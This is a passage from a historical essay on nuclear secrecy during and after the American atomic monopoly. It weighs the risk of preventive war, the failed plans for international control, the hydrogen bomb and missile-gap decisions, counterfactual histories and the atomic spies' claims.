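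That difference matters because many of the most alarming statements could refer to either kind of war. Still, Trachtenberg's dates fit the record well. Matthews and Anderson spoke publicly in 1950, Eisenhower wrote to Dulles in 1953, and the Joint Chiefs' study group made its suggestion in 1954. By then the United States had enough bombs to do enormous damage and could see its advantage disappearing.

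The Office of Net Assessment study attributes American restraint mainly to moral aversion. It doubts that mistaken forecasts of when the Soviets would have a bomb explain why preventive war got so little serious attention before 1949. Even if American experts thought they had ten years, the study argues, someone should have been asking what to do in that time.

The study also mentions an argument by the diplomat George Kennan that made preventive war look unnecessary. Kennan thought Soviet leaders were hostile but patient, because they believed the course of history would lead to their victory. He argued that if the United States contained them for long enough, their confidence and system would decay. An official who believed this could see the Soviet Union growing stronger and still think that waiting favored the United States.

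Wellerstein's book gives more weight to Truman himself. Lauder, in *The Burden of the Bomb*, quotes its conclusion that Truman gathered control over the weapons in his own office "to make sure they were not used again". This conclusion explains why Truman fought so hard over custody. Wellerstein also relies more on documents from the time than on memoirs. The conclusion is harder to reconcile with NSC 30 or with the large arsenal Truman left behind. Lauder answers that Truman often approved one small step at a time, and that bureaucratic momentum and fear of the Soviet Union carried the programme further than he had wanted.

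Truman seems to have hated the bomb and, separately, refused to start a war. His hatred of the bomb would have mattered most once a war had begun and his generals wanted to use it. In peacetime, his refusal to start a war mattered more, and many other American leaders shared it.

### What a longer monopoly might have risked

Four years without a preventive war prove little by themselves. Even if the chance of one had been 10 per cent a year, the United States would have had a 66 per cent chance (0.9⁴) of avoiding one for all four years. The actions of Truman and his advisers are much better evidence, and they suggest a lower figure. Truman kept the bombs out of military custody, held down military spending during the Berlin crisis and responded to the blockade by supplying the city with food and coal. A reasonable guess is that the chance of him deliberately starting a preventive war was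 about 1 per cent a year, though nobody can measure it.

Without leaks, the monopoly would most likely have lasted until 1951, when Truman was still president. He would have had several hundred bombs, better bombers and more accurate crews. But the stockpile might have grown more slowly than it did, because part of its growth after 1949 was a reaction to the Soviet bomb and the Korean War.

Suppose the annual chance was 1 per cent for the first four years, then 2 per cent for two more as American forces grew stronger. The total chance of a preventive war would be 1 − 0.99⁴ × 0.98², or about 7.7 per cent, compared with 3.9 per cent for the actual four-year monopoly. Even a rise of one percentage point in the annual risk would make the two extra years about as dangerous as the first four.

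A different president could have changed these numbers more than a few hundred bombs would. Most observers expected Truman to lose the 1948 election to Thomas Dewey. There is no good reason to think Dewey wanted a preventive war, but a president who had not faced the decisions of August 1945 might have given the military control of the bombs sooner, which could have mattered a great deal in a crisis such as Korea.

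A later Soviet bomb would also have delayed the period in which the American lead was shrinking. That period actually began under Truman, when the United States had 170 bombs. If it had begun in 1951 or 1952, most of it would have fallen under Eisenhower, who would have taken office with more than 800 bombs when the Soviet Union had only a handful. An attack would have looked more likely to succeed than it did in 1954.

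Eisenhower feared Soviet retaliation, but he also objected to preventive war because of what would follow a victory. In June 1954 he asked a group of senior officers what they would do with a victory. He said it would leave them with a vast area from the Elbe to Vladivostok that had no government or communications, only starvation and disaster. That problem would have existed even if the Soviet Union had never built a bomb.

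## Secrecy, misjudgement and the failure of international control

Secrecy could also make a catastrophic war more likely even if no one planned a preventive one. A government that cannot see its rival's weapons has to guess how many there are. Guessing too low may mean losing a war, while guessing too high seems only to waste money, so each government tends to arm against the largest force the other might have.

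Suppose each of two countries wants *r* times as many missiles as the other has, and each overestimates the other's force by a fraction *e*. Each time a country responds, it builds up to *r*(1 + *e*) times the other's true number. If both want equality (*r* = 1), overestimate by half (*e* = 0.5) and start with 100 missiles, the first to respond builds up to 150 and the other to 225. After five responses, one side has about 760. With accurate counts, both would have stayed at 100. But if each were content with half the other's force, *r*(1 + *e*) would be 0.75, and neither would build more. Secrecy therefore accelerates an arms race most when both sides insist on at least matching each other.

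Real governments run short of money before such a race gets far. But larger arsenals would kill more people in any war, and a government that thinks it has fallen behind may be quicker to strike in a crisis.

### Bohr's open world

Niels Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in the autumn of 1943, and the British told him about the bomb project. He took his worries to Churchill in May 1944 and to Roosevelt that August. His *Open Letter to the United Nations* (Bohr, 1950) quotes at length from the memorandum he wrote for Roosevelt. He warned that "any temporary advantage, however great, may be outweighed by a perpetual menace". Promises would not be enough, he argued, because countries could build bombs in secret. They would have to open their factories and military preparations to one another, and none would do that without a guarantee of its own safety.

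Bohr wanted the Americans and British to approach Moscow before the bomb was ready. In March 1945 he added that a later approach might look like an attempt at coercion. He thought governments could only learn whether the others were sincere by asking what each would concede. The first talks need not reveal technical secrets, because a diplomat could ask what other governments would do if the possibilities physicists already discussed came true.

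Roosevelt and Churchill rejected the idea in a secret note of 19 September 1944, *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), named after the British codename for the project. They also ordered enquiries to make sure that Bohr was not leaking information, "particularly to the Russians". *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of early plans for controlling the bomb, quotes Churchill's opinion that Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes". Bohr had left his meeting with Roosevelt believing he had made an impression. Four days after the note, Vannevar Bush wrote in *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944) that he and General Groves saw little danger of Bohr being indiscreet.

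The note was so secret that, after Roosevelt died, American officials had no authenticated copy of what he and Churchill had agreed, and Stimson had to ask the British for a photocopy.

Approaching Stalin in 1944 would have given away very little, because Soviet spies were already reporting on the project. Stalin therefore knew that his allies were building a bomb and hiding it from him, which can only have added to his distrust. But he might not have believed a friendly offer. His secret police chief had suspected the British of planting the report from which Moscow first learned that a bomb was feasible.

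Bohr tried again in May 1948, with a memorandum for the American Secretary of State. He now wanted the United States to offer full mutual openness, whether or not Moscow was likely to accept. He argued that a government that refused would be admitting a lack of confidence in its own cause. In his letter to the United Nations of 9 June 1950, he publicly called for an "open world", in which people in every country would know about social conditions, technical enterprises and military preparations in all the others.

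Bohr acknowledged that openness would demand more of countries that had built new social systems in "temporary seclusion", a polite reference to the Soviet Union. An American president who accepted his offer would have had to give up military secrets, while Stalin would also have had to let foreigners, and perhaps his own citizens, see how he governed.

### The Franck Report

Some of the scientists who built the bomb thought that trust in any American offer of international control would depend on how the United States revealed the weapon. Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) argued in *The Franck Report*, written to the government from the project's Chicago laboratory on 11 June 1945, that secrecy could protect the country for only a few years, since Soviet physicists had understood the basic facts in 1940. They thought other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American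 head start and eight to ten to draw level.

The Franck Report argued that every great power would want to prevent nuclear war and that only a lack of trust could stand in the way. It warned that if the United States secretly prepared a nuclear weapon and suddenly dropped it on a city, other countries would find it hard to believe that the Americans wanted to abolish such weapons. The report proposed a demonstration in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of all the United Nations. The United States could still use the bomb on Japan later, if the other countries approved and perhaps after an ultimatum.

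If no agreement was possible, the Franck Report favoured delaying even a demonstration, so that other countries would enter the race reluctantly and without knowing that a bomb worked. This argument for more secrecy conflicts with the report's main proposal, because an explosion on a desert island would have proved to every government that a bomb was possible, just as Hiroshima did.

Their prediction about trust is hard to test. Stalin did take the bombing of Japan as a move against the Soviet Union, but he already distrusted his allies. A demonstration of the bomb might have frightened him less, though it would hardly have persuaded him not to build his own.

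### Three plans for control

In December 1945 Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy. To prepare for it, a State Department committee under Dean Acheson asked five consultants, led by David Lilienthal and including Oppenheimer, to write a plan. They worked on it almost full-time for more than seven weeks. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) is usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal Report.

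The consultants wanted an international Atomic Development Authority to own the uranium mines and run every plant that could make bomb material, because they did not think inspectors could police uranium plants run by individual countries. Any such plant outside the Authority would be a violation in itself, so inspectors would not have to work out its purpose. The Authority would spread its plants among several countries. If one government seized those on its soil, the others would have a clear warning and could take over the plants on theirs.

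The United States would disclose its secrets in stages. Delegates would need some theoretical information during the talks. The Authority would receive most of the remaining science when it was set up, production methods when it was ready to run plants, and the design of the bomb last. Acheson's committee, which included Groves, estimated that the first disclosures might shorten a determined five-year bomb programme by as much as a year. Barnard and his colleagues accepted that risk because they thought the monopoly could not last and that secret national programmes would be a "constant source of fear, incitement and friction".

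Part of the plan depended on a technical mistake. The consultants hoped to "denature" reactor fuel by adding another isotope, so that countries could use it for power but not easily for bombs. Other scientists and Groves soon criticised the idea, and it never became a reliable safeguard.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants and changed their plan. In his speech of 14 June, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators and said that no country should be able to veto it. He argued that a government could seize one of the Authority's plants and have a bomb within twelve months, which would leave no time for a long debate. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) notes that automatic punishment went much further than Acheson and Lilienthal had recommended.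 Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on 19 June with a plan that began with the destruction of American bombs.

| | Acheson–Lilienthal | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Theory first, production methods later, bomb design last | Enough to understand the plan first, then more at each stage | Scientific exchange through a UN committee |
| Control | An international authority owns mines and runs dangerous plants | The authority runs dangerous plants, and licenses and inspects the rest | A second UN committee checks that countries obey the treaty |
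| Punishment | No automatic penalties; a seizure warns other countries | Swift penalties, with no veto | Each country's own laws, and Security Council action subject to the veto |
| American bombs | Production stops at some later stage, with no fixed date | Production stops once control works | Destroyed within three months of the treaty taking effect |

### Why Moscow refused

The order of the steps in Baruch's plan favoured the United States. The Authority would begin by surveying the world's uranium, so the Soviet Union would have to reveal its deposits while the Americans still had their bombs and were making more. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, complained that Moscow held only "two cards": American ignorance of its uranium and of its scientific progress. Baruch was asking the Soviet Union to give up both before the Americans decided whether to continue with the plan.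 As Zaidi and Dafoe point out, the United States could have left the scheme after the survey, having lost very little.

Inspection could also have helped the Americans plan an attack, because inspectors would have filled the gaps in the air force's list of Soviet targets. Stalin opposed foreign missions on Soviet soil, and his advisers assumed the West would dominate any international agency. One of them, the physicist Dmitri Skobeltsyn, thought the agency would probably be American in practice.

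Zaidi and Dafoe regard this conflict between transparency and security as a basic obstacle to arms control. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Americans insist on at least an 80 per cent chance of finding a hidden bomb plant, and that inspectors must be able to visit 80 per cent of suspicious sites to achieve it. If Stalin thinks that opening more than 30 per cent of those sites would expose him to attack, no level of inspection will satisfy both governments, even if neither intends to cheat.

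Gromyko's plan had the opposite fault, because it would have required the Americans to destroy their bombs before they could check what the Soviet Union was doing. Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow, called the plan disingenuous and said it obscured the basic issue of inspection. In July, according to the newspaper report *Atomic Energy*, Gromyko told a private meeting that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection and that only cooperation could guarantee control.

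The two sides spent much of their time arguing about the veto, which mattered less. If a great power broke the treaty, the others could threaten war whether or not the Security Council had voted. At the end of December 1946, ten of the commission's twelve members voted for the American plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet Union then opposed it in the Security Council, where it had a veto.

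### What secrecy did to the talks

Secrecy had already weakened the case for a deal inside the American government. Groves told officials that the monopoly might last twenty years, partly because he was secretly buying up the world's uranium. He would not discuss the purchases, so people who didn't have access to that information could not challenge his reasoning. Bush, Conant and Szilard expected a Soviet bomb much sooner, but secrecy rules made it harder for them to argue this in late 1944 and early 1945. Zaidi and Dafoe trace Truman's confidence in a long monopoly in early 1946 directly to Groves. A president who expected to lose the monopoly in four years would have had a stronger reason to bargain with it.

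American officials also worried that talks on international control might reveal how few bombs they had, or expose the uranium scheme. In February 1946, newspapers reported a Soviet atomic spy ring in Canada, and American support for international control fell sharply. Groves may have been the source of the story, though it could also have come from the FBI. Many people believed there was a single "atomic secret" that a spy could steal, and scientists had little success in explaining that there was no such thing.

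Diplomats can also use secrecy to make peace. A government can privately offer a concession that hawks at home would punish if they knew. Zaidi and Dafoe give Richard Nixon's approach to China as an example. In 1946, however, both sides made their main offers in public and used them as propaganda. Baruch repeatedly told Americans that the veto was vital, which left him little room to give way on it. The talks might have gone better with more openness about the bomb and more private bargaining.

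### Whether Stalin would have accepted any plan

All of this may have made no difference, because Stalin wanted his own bomb. He had ordered a crash programme ten months before Baruch spoke, and some forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given it up. OSTI's *international control*, a US Department of Energy history, reports that a Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that his government was not interested in the American proposals. The Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection that includes papers from Stalin's files, shows that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely without necessarily thinking an agreement possible or even desirable.

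Gromyko added that Stalin understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons either. This leaves open what Stalin might have done if he had believed an American offer. But to convince him, the Americans would have had to disarm early, which they could not safely do without the inspections he refused. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that better policymaking would probably not have produced an agreement, and that one would have required very different circumstances, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or much less conflict over Europe.

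This is convincing about 1946. An approach in 1944, while the two countries were still fighting Germany together, might have had a slightly better chance, but one in twenty seems a generous estimate. But Bohr's argument for openness doesn't depend entirely on disarmament. Two governments that intend to keep their bombs may still be safer if each knows what the other has. Two later American decisions give some evidence about this.

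### The hydrogen bomb decision

After the Soviet test of August 1949, a small group of American officials and scientists argued in secret about whether to build a hydrogen bomb. The scientists on the Atomic Energy Commission's General Advisory Committee unanimously opposed developing it. Edward Teller, the physicist who had pushed the idea since 1942, wanted a crash programme.

On 27 January 1950 Klaus Fuchs signed his confession in London. Four days later Truman ordered the Commission to continue its work on the hydrogen bomb, and about six weeks after that he ordered an all-out effort, according to *The H-Bomb* (Hirsch and Mathews, 1990). Hirsch and Mathews are unsure whether the Fuchs case affected the first order but certain that it influenced the second. Fuchs had attended a secret conference on the weapon at Los Alamos in 1946, so the Soviet Union might already have had the American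 ideas.

Those ideas were wrong. Within months of Truman's first order, calculations at Los Alamos showed that the design known to Fuchs would not work. Hans Bethe, who had led the laboratory's theoretical division, wrote in a secret 1952 history that Soviet scientists who relied on Fuchs's information would have failed in the same way. He later said that the Americans could have done the calculations earlier, because they already had the data. Truman had therefore ordered a crash programme partly out of fear that the Soviet Union had stolen a design that did not work.

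Secrecy doesn't fully explain this mistake. More physicists would have checked Teller's figures if he had published them, but the advisers with access to the secret work had been sceptical, and Truman overruled them. More openness in Washington also wouldn't have revealed anything about Soviet work. Truman was mistaken about what Fuchs had given the Soviet Union, but he was right to suspect that he had a rival, since it tested an intermediate type of hydrogen bomb in August 1953.

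Neither government had a way to find out whether the other would hold back. A promise not to test hydrogen bombs might have been easier to check than a ban on atomic bombs, because American aircraft had detected the 1949 Soviet atomic test from outside Soviet territory. Bush urged Acheson, by then Secretary of State, to postpone the first American hydrogen bomb test. Bush and Oppenheimer feared that Soviet scientists would learn from the fallout.

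The test went ahead in November 1952. Hirsch and Mathews think its debris may have given Soviet scientists an essential clue to the design that finally worked, and Bethe agreed that a competent group could have found such a clue. Their evidence is mainly that this was technically possible and that the full Soviet hydrogen bomb came three years later, about as long as it would have taken to develop. They have better evidence for Britain, whose scientists learned the key to the design from debris of the 1955 Soviet test, using samples supplied by the Americans.

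### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile, a rocket that could carry a nuclear weapon to the United States. Two months later it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Soviet secrecy made it hard for Americans to know how many missiles would follow. By the summer of 1958 the CIA and the air force thought the Soviet Union might have several hundred as early as 1959 with a crash effort, and almost certainly would by 1960 or 1961. They expected thousands later in the 1960s.

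In 1961 new intelligence showed that the Soviet Union had almost no intercontinental ballistic missiles. Daniel Ellsberg, who had worked on the problem as a RAND analyst, later put the number at four, all at one site in northern Russia. The United States had about forty. If the forecast of "several hundred" meant 300, it was 75 times Ellsberg's figure.

The supposed missile gap frightened American planners because several hundred Soviet missiles could have destroyed most of their bombers on the ground. The United States rushed to build its own missiles, and some years later the Soviet Union began a large build-up too. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had encouraged belief in the gap by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", a bluff that was possible only because nobody abroad could count them.

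This is the clearest case of secrecy feeding an arms race, but analysts who lack information don't always assume the worst. In 1949, with very little evidence from inside the Soviet Union, the CIA predicted that the first Soviet bomb would come about four years later than it did. The shock of that mistake may have made later analysts more willing to believe high estimates.

Once American planners knew how weak Soviet nuclear forces were, they could worry less about a surprise attack, but Khrushchev then had to worry about what they knew. In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defence, let Moscow know in a speech that the Americans had discovered its weakness. Khrushchev had withdrawn an ultimatum over Berlin only four days earlier, and Soviet leaders may have taken the speech as a deliberate humiliation. It may also have made them more anxious to catch up, and putting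 missiles in Cuba the following year was attractive partly because it would help them do so.

### Showing strength without showing how

The effects of disclosure depend on what a government reveals, since it can let others count its weapons without teaching them how to build one. Bohr wanted free access to both scientific discoveries and military preparations. The Acheson–Lilienthal consultants came closer to separating the two, since they would have kept the design of the bomb secret until the end.

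| What a government reveals | Effect on a rival's fears | Help to a country building a bomb |
|---|---|---|
| The number of weapons | Corrects a guess that is too high or too low | Very little |
| That a weapon works | Raises them | A great deal before Hiroshima, almost none afterwards |
| The location of plants | Makes hidden production less likely, but gives an attacker targets | Little |
| Designs and production methods | Does little to calm them | A great deal |

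American law after 1946 treated the size of the stockpile and the design of the bomb as parts of the same secret. The government could have published the size and kept the design secret, and a foreign engineer would have learned almost nothing useful from knowing that the United States had fewer than ten bombs at the end of 1946. Stalin would have learned that an American attack could not destroy his country. He might then have felt less need to build his own bomb quickly, but he might also have taken more risks in Berlin, since revealing a small arsenal is more dangerous when a country relies on it for deterrence.

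Intentions are harder to show, because a government can change them after the inspectors leave. It can still make some plans harder to carry out, for instance by sending its army home or by keeping bombs apart from the crews that would drop them. Truman did both for a time, but his secrecy about the stockpile made it harder for Moscow to tell how unready he was for war.

The two kinds of information are also hard to separate in practice. An inspector who can confirm that a plant makes reactor fuel will probably learn something about how the plant works. A nuclear test shows a rival that a bomb exists, and the debris reveals something about what is inside it. Satellites partly solved the problem in the 1960s by letting each government count the other's missile sites without sending anyone into the country. The photographs did not show how to build a warhead, though they did give the locations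 of potential targets.

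## Alternative histories: what longer concealment would have changed

To judge whether longer concealment would have been safer, we have to compare the real Cold War with alternatives whose outcomes nobody can check. People therefore tend to imagine the ones that suit their politics. Admirers of the atomic spies, for example, imagine an American attack that the Soviet bomb prevented, while critics of the spies imagine that Stalin would not have dared to back a war in Korea without the bomb.

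### Rules for a usable counterfactual

Tetlock and Belkin (2020), in a book first published in 1996, proposed six criteria for telling plausible counterfactuals from implausible ones. *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals* (Virmajoki, 2020) discusses all six. A good counterfactual states exactly what changes and what is supposed to follow. It alters as few established facts as possible, and its steps don't contradict each other. Its reasoning from cause to effect fits accepted theory and known statistical patterns, and the counterfactual has other testable implications.

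Counterfactual arguments often contain steps that contradict each other. Levy (2015), in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, gives the example of Robert Fogel, who argued that the American economy could have developed without railways, partly because someone would have invented the car sooner. Jon Elster objected that people who could build cars could also have built railways.

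Levy gives the survival of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in June 1914 as an example of a small change, because the plot to kill him was more likely to fail than to succeed. The historian still has to say how he survived, because Austria might have reacted differently to a shot that missed him and killed his wife than to no attack at all.

An alternative history that depends on a long chain of events is weak because the probabilities multiply. If five steps each have an 80 per cent chance, all five happen only 33 per cent of the time. People may also respond to a change in ways that bring back the original outcome. If Stalin's spies had failed, for instance, he could have put more people to work on the bomb. Once people know how something turned out, they tend to think it was always likely, so the peace of 1945–49 probably looks more certain now than it did then.

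Virmajoki doubts that the change always has to be small. An unlikely change can still show what caused what, though it is harder to judge because there are few similar historical cases. The first of the three histories in the table fits this description, since it requires a far-fetched change but helps to show what effects the bombing of Hiroshima had.

| History | First bomb | Next bomb | Political setting |
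|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | The end of a world war, then the Cold War under Truman and Stalin |
| Fission stays unpublished until after 1945 | Probably the United States, mid- to late 1950s | Probably the Soviet Union, soon afterwards | A Cold War already under way, after Stalin's death |
| Only the Allies know, and nothing leaks | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, about 1951 | Truman and Stalin, with several hundred American bombs |
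| The Americans share all the science in 1945 | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, about 1948 | Truman and Stalin, around the time of the Berlin blockade |

### Fission stays unpublished until after 1945

Silence from the Berlin researchers would not have been enough to keep fission out of print for seven years, because researchers in Paris had nearly found it too. At the pre-war rate of one discovery in about eight laboratory-years, three laboratories working steadily would have had less than a one in ten chance of all failing to find it by the end of 1945. The war would have interrupted their work, but keeping fission unpublished that long would still have taken a lot of luck.

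Avoiding a wartime bomb would have required a much smaller change. Even if the physicists had published everything, the American government could have declined to pay for the factories, as the German government did. But every government would then have known about fission in 1945, and the first bomb might have come around 1950.

Slow Boring's *The tragedy of the Manhattan Project* goes further and imagines that Hitler never came to power. Without a war, nobody rushes to fund a bomb. Physicists build a few research reactors over many years and look for a cheap way to make electricity. Military uses come later, as tanks came after the internal combustion engine. By Tetlock and Belkin's rules this changes far too much, since it removes the Second World War to slow down one technology. But the point about funding also applies if fission appears in print in 1946, since no government would have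 spent at the wartime rate on an idea that might not work.

In reality, the first bomb was tested six and a half years after the discovery of fission, following three years of emergency spending. At the same pace, work starting in early 1946 would have led to a test in the second half of 1952. A slower peacetime programme might have taken until 1955 or 1958. Stalin died on 5 March 1953, so he would probably never have had a bomb or faced one.

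The United States would still have been the most likely to build a bomb first, because it was rich and the war had not damaged its industry. But Soviet physicists would have read the same papers at the same time, and neither government would have had Hiroshima as evidence that the effort was worth the money. Each might have started a secret program and worried about the other's.

Stalin's death is the most hopeful part of this history, because his refusal to allow inspections was one of the main obstacles to international control. But a good outcome still needs several steps. With invented numbers, a 70 per cent chance that the first bomb comes after his death, a 10 per cent chance that his successors accept inspections, and an 80 per cent chance that the agreement lasts give a combined chance of less than 6 per cent. Even 10 per cent for inspections may be too high, since Khrushchev relied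 on secrecy for his missile bluff.

The danger would have come later. The United States tested a hydrogen device seven years after its first atomic bomb, so on the same timetable a country that got its first atomic bomb in 1956 would have had a hydrogen device in 1963. Both sides might then have built large arsenals without any leader having seen what one bomb does to a city. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Robert Oppenheimer believed by late 1944 that only the bomb's use would make the public understand it well enough to avoid a nuclear catastrophe. If he was right, the first use might have come in the 1960s and involved hundreds of bombs instead of two.

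### Only the Allies know, and nothing leaks

A more suspicious Soviet agent might have sent the spy Theodore Hall away. According to The Nation's *One Brother Gave the Soviets the A-Bomb. The Other Got a Medal*, Hall and his friend Saville Sax each found a Soviet agent in New York in October 1944. The agents doubted them until Hall produced convincing information about the bomb project.

It is much harder to imagine every spy failing. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Soviet intelligence sources claimed that ten agents of similar calibre to Klaus Fuchs worked in the West. The sources had reasons to boast, but even if each of ten spies had an 80 per cent chance of passing on nothing useful, the chance of all ten failing would be only 11 per cent. This history therefore requires many small changes that together amount to a large one.

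This scenario's effects are easier to trace, because the United States still bombs Japan and Stalin still orders a crash programme. The first Soviet test would most likely have come in 1951, about two years late. Joseph Albright and Marcia Kunstel, who wrote a book about Hall, estimate that he and Fuchs sped up the Soviet bomb by two to five years. If five years is right, Britain would have become the second nuclear power with its test in October 1952.

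Without a Soviet bomb, Stalin might not have backed North Korea's invasion of the South in June 1950. There might then have been no Korean War, and without the war Truman would have had less reason to build up American forces. If Stalin had backed the invasion anyway, American troops would have fought the Chinese while only the United States had atomic bombs.

The Korean War gives some idea of what Truman would have done if the Soviet Union had not yet had the bomb. He had far more atomic bombs than the Soviets but used none in Korea. The few Soviet bombs may have made him more careful, but so may the Soviet army's threat to Western Europe, which did not depend on them.

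### The Americans share all the science in 1945

Henry Stimson urged Truman in September 1945 to approach Moscow directly, so someone in power did consider a form of sharing. Levy warns, however, that an option isn't a small change to history if leaders rejected it because they thought its disadvantages were too great, and Truman rejected sharing deliberately.

A different president is a more promising starting point. Henry Wallace, who later criticised the Baruch Plan, was vice-president until January 1945. If Roosevelt had kept him on the ticket in 1944, Wallace would have become president when Roosevelt died in April 1945. But he would also have chosen other advisers and probably followed another policy in Europe, so we could not tell whether any change in the Cold War came from sharing the science or from something else.

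Sharing would have helped Stalin less than it seems, because his spies had already supplied much of the science and his managers still had to find uranium. It would mainly have helped by letting ordinary Soviet engineers read about production methods. Dean Acheson's committee had feared that more limited disclosures might save the Soviets a year. If sharing had saved them that much time, their first test would have come in 1948, possibly during the Berlin blockade. Stalin might have been bolder over Berlin with a bomb, or the Americans might have been more careful.

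Other countries would have gained more. Britain would probably have had a bomb well before 1952, and governments that had no spies at Los Alamos would have received the same help. Two nuclear countries form one pair that might go to war by mistake, while five form ten. But the Federation of American Scientists cites Kenneth Waltz, a political scientist who argued that nuclear weapons discouraged India and Pakistan from fighting conventional wars. It also suggests that Niels Bohr saw some benefit in the spread of the bomb, because he thought it would make war impossible to win.

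### The spies' defence

Some of the spies said they were trying to make the world safer. Alan Nunn May, a physicist who worked on the project in Canada, called his spying a contribution to "the safety of mankind". David Greenglass, a technician at Los Alamos, testified that he thought two great powers with the bomb would offset each other. Fuchs instead said in his confession that he had complete confidence in Soviet policy when he began spying.

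Hall's explanations changed over time. In 1944 he told his first Soviet contact that the Soviet Union was the only country that "could be trusted with such a terrible thing", and that it needed to know about the bomb to avoid blackmail at a peace conference, according to The Bulwark's *A Misleading New Portrait of an Atomic Spy*. In a statement reported by The Spokesman-Review's *Suspected Spy Tells Story After 50 Years*, he said he had worried about an American monopoly if a depression followed the war. In 1998 he told CNN that a monopoly could have turned one nation into a menace. He also suggested in the 1990s that without the leaks the United States might have dropped an atomic bomb on China in 1949 or the early 1950s.

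His later supporters are more certain. David Lindorff, a journalist who wrote a book about Hall, makes the case in ScheerPost's *The Un-Oppenheimer* (2024). He points out that American officials expected the Soviet Union to need many years to build a bomb, and that the war had devastated the country. Yet the United States went on to mass-produce atomic bombs. Lindorff says the Pentagon calculated that 400 of them would end the Soviet Union as an industrial society, and that the United States planned to have that many by 1950. He sees no reason for such an arsenal except a plan to attack first. In The Nation he argues that the early Soviet bomb thwarted the plan, and gives the Hall brothers some credit for the 77 years without nuclear war that followed Nagasaki. (The other brother, Edward, designed American missiles.)

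*How Klaus Fuchs's treachery may have averted Armageddon*, a Spectator review of a biography of Fuchs, argues that his spying helped end the Cold War in stalemate instead of nuclear war. But it says nobody can know whether nuclear weapons would have been used more if only one side had had them.

### What the critics reply

A government might build 400 bombs to deter the Soviet army from invading Western Europe, or to win a war that Stalin had started, so the arsenal doesn't prove that anyone planned to attack first. The surviving war plans mostly cover how to fight a war, regardless of who starts it.

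The dates are an even bigger problem for Lindorff's argument. He himself says that American planners worried about the Soviet Union having enough bombs to retaliate, which they expected in the mid-1950s. It did not have that many when it tested one in August 1949. The American stockpile more than quadrupled between the end of 1949 and the end of 1952. If the United States really intended to attack before the Soviet Union could retaliate, its best chance came in those years, after the leaks had helped the Soviet Union build a bomb, but it did not attack.

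The Bulwark adds that the Americans did not use the bomb even during the Berlin blockade, when they had no atomic retaliation to fear. The Federation of American Scientists likewise concludes that the West "was not inclined" to exploit its advantage. Truman was prepared to use the bomb if war broke out, however, so The Bulwark goes too far in saying that the United States never considered using it in that period.

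The Bulwark also blames the leaks for helping Stalin. He allowed Kim Il-sung, the North Korean leader, to invade the South only after the Soviet Union had its own bomb. Stalin had other reasons by then, so the timing is suggestive at best. But if the bomb did embolden him, the spies shared some responsibility for a war that killed well over a million people.

The same article questions Hall's motives because of what he said in 1944. If the Soviet Union was the only country he trusted with the bomb, he was not seeking a balance. His motives matter for judging him, but his spying could have helped prevent a war even if he wanted Stalin to win.

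The defence also depends on how much sooner the Soviets got the bomb because of the leaks. If it was two years, the spies can take credit only for preventing an attack that would have happened during two more years without a Soviet bomb, or later as a result of them. According to The Nation, Hall also expected a standoff to lead to a ban on nuclear weapons, but it led to an arms race instead.

### Did Hiroshima create a taboo?

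No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. Tannenwald's *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (2005) attributes much of this restraint to a taboo, a widely shared revulsion that makes even small nuclear weapons seem unacceptable. Battlefield strikes and other uses that some American officials once found plausible became practically unthinkable. Tannenwald's *The Nuclear Taboo* adds that this restraint was not inevitable after 1945, and that many reasonable people expected further use.

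If seeing what happened to Hiroshima helped create the taboo against using nuclear weapons, a history without Hiroshima is somewhat less appealing. The cleanest way to test this is to imagine that the Americans have the bomb but Japan surrenders before 6 August 1945, since this removes only the bomb's use.

In that history, Truman might have entered the Korean War with a very different view of the bomb. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2015) says that the civilian casualties in Japan, and later the power of hydrogen bombs, led him to regard both these and atomic bombs as "weapons of last resort". Without the bombing of Japan, a State Department official named Emmerson also could not have objected to atomic bombing as he did during the Korean War. He warned that if "the next atomic bomb" fell on an Asian population, revulsion would spread throughout Asia.

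The memory of Hiroshima restrained some Americans within a few years, but it did not create a taboo by itself. In 1955 President Eisenhower said that the United States could use nuclear weapons "just exactly as you would use a bullet or anything else".

Tannenwald attributes the growth of the nuclear taboo partly to a worldwide grassroots movement against nuclear weapons. Union of Concerned Scientists' *What Is the Nuclear Taboo and Is Putin About to Break It?* lists her other causes as pressure from countries without nuclear weapons, the United Nations, and the eventual stalemate between the superpowers. These all took years to develop. A critic quoted in Institute for Policy Studies' *Is the Nuclear Taboo More of a Deterrent Than Deterrence* thinks she neglects popular culture, including photographs of Hiroshima. The two accounts fit together fairly well, since campaigners could show people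 the photographs.

Hydrogen bomb tests might have caused some of the horror that Hiroshima did. The American tests of 1954 alarmed leaders on both sides without destroying a city. But the atomic bombs of 1950 were much weaker than hydrogen bombs. Without Hiroshima, American generals could have presented them as larger versions of ordinary bombs, and Korea would have been the obvious place to try them.

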